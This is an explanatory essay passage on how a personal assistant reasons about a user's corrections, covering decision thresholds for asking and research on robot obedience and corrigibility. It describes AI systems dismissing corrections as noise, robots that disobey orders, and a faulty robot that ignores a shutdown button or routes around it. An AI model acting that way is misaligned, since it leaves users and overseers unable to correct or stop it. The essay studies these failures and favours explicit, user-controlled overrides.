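The assistant should keep when p is below 0.1, because the expected loss from keeping, 10p, is then less than the loss of 1 from asking. It should discard when p is above 0.75, because the expected loss from discarding, 4(1 - p), is then less than 1. Between 0.1 and 0.75, it should ask.

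If the assistant couldn't ask, it should discard the record once p was above about 0.29, since wrongly keeping the record does more harm than wrongly discarding it. At that threshold, either guess does about 2.9 units of harm on average, so a question that would do more harm than that is never worth asking. If the assistant has already interrupted the user five times today, another question may well reach that limit.

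The higher the stakes, the less doubt the assistant needs before it should ask. If acting on an outdated preference would mean a loss of 100, perhaps because the assistant is about to sign something for Mara, it should ask once p exceeds 0.01.

Unreliable answers make questions less useful. Suppose Mara's answer points to the right explanation only 80% of the time, whether or not she has changed. Asking then has an expected loss of 1.8 + 1.2p, which includes 1 for the interruption and the loss from a 20% chance of making the wrong decision. Asking is best only when p is between about 0.20 and 0.42. A good probe, such as a real choice between two answers about soup, can therefore be much more useful than asking Mara whether she thinks she has changed.

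When the assistant only has to predict the person's next request, it doesn't need to decide whether the person changed or its model was wrong. It can average the predictions of both explanations, as in Bayesian change-point detection. But averaging doesn't work for deciding whether to send a message in the person's name, because the assistant must either send it or not.

### How an assistant can explain a correction away

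All of this assumes that the assistant takes Mara's corrections seriously. If it is confident enough in its model of her, it can treat every correction as noise or a passing mood, and its reasoning may look sound each time.

Suppose the assistant is 99% confident that a user prefers short answers, and she writes, "Please give me the full version from now on." The assistant assumes that someone who prefers long answers is nine times as likely to write this as someone who prefers short ones but is having an anxious day. Her message lowers the odds in favour of short answers from 99:1 to 11:1. If she repeats the request on two other occasions and the assistant treats each as separate evidence, the odds become about 7:1 in favour of long answers. But if it attributes all three requests to one anxious week, the second and third add almost no evidence, and it keeps sending three-line answers.

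Gershman (2018) argues in *How to never be wrong* that people can reason rationally and still keep a belief despite contrary evidence, because they can blame the failed prediction partly on an extra assumption. The LessWrong post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of an AI that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person begs for chocolate, the AI may decide that they are biased against admitting they like something so plain.

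Some willingness to doubt what people ask for is useful, though. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a self-driving car whose owner takes over because it is going too fast in snow with one in which a child accidentally switches on manual control. Only the first car should obey. In their mathematical model, a person knows what she wants but sometimes makes mistakes when giving a robot orders. The robot learns her preferences from the orders, then either obeys or does what it thinks she would like better. They prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that it does better if she makes mistakes. To do better, it must sometimes disobey. As it learns more about her, it obeys less, until it follows only her correct orders.

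The proof requires the robot to have a correct model of the person, and Milli and colleagues used simulations to see what happens when it doesn't. A robot that lacked some of the features the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the right ones, and eventually did as well as possible. This suggests that an assistant should include a feature such as topic even if it isn't sure that topic matters. But the simulated robots received a long series of orders in varied situations. Mara has made only thirty choices, so extra features could easily fit them by chance.

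They also propose a way for the robot to notice that its features are inadequate. It obeys every order for a trial period (ten orders in the simulation) and checks, for each order separately, whether any preferences would make that order the best option. If it often finds none, it probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. Suppose Mara can choose among answers of 50, 150 and 300 words, and the model's only feature is length, with a score that rises or falls steadily. The best answer is then always the shortest or the longest, so no setting of the model can explain her choosing 150 words. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

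Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied that a system that guards against some errors in its model will still ignore corrections when it has others. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine is unsure what a person values and treats her behaviour as evidence. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe route worth 1 to the person or a risky one worth 2 half the time and -50 otherwise. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it calculates the -50 as +54 and takes the risky route whatever she tells it. A faulty robot takes a route worth -50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if she got the maximum of 2 in every other case, the robot would do more harm than good on average.

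Giving her a button that asks the robot to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that it does better by carrying on. The outcome improves if the designer programs the robot to shut down on command regardless of its calculations. She can then order the safe route and shut the robot down if it goes the other way, which is worth 0.9 on average. This still fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the place where the button works.

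Later work has mostly accepted both results. *Human Control* (2023) notes that a wrong starting belief can make such a system ignore the instructions meant to correct it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the case for deference holds only for systems that have well-founded uncertainty and a correct model of people. Few assistants can be sure they meet both conditions.

Both analyses also assume that the person's preferences never change. If Mara's preferences do change, the problem gets worse. A robot that has learned her old preferences well will treat her new orders as mistakes, and the longer her record, the longer it will resist. Discounting old evidence also helps here, because it limits how confident the assistant can become, and so how many corrections it needs before it revises its estimate of her preferences.

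For an assistant like Mara's, the simplest protection is to follow an explicit correction first and diagnose it afterwards. Sending her the full version when she asks for it takes little effort and is easy to reverse. The diagnosis affects how the assistant uses her old choices and how it answers her next question when she hasn't said what she wants. A setting that she can change herself and that overrides the assistant's inferences works like Carey's programmed shutdown, because neither depends on the model being right. There are exceptions, such as when a person has asked the assistant to hold her to an earlier decision. The assistant should then tell her that it is declining to follow the correction and why, so that she can object.

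When the assistant attributes a correction to a mood, it should treat that as a prediction that the correction will stop applying when the mood passes. If it thinks Mara wants long answers because she is having an anxious week, it can record a date by which it expects her to want short ones again. If she still asks for long answers after that date, it should drop that explanation and count all her requests as evidence of her preferences.
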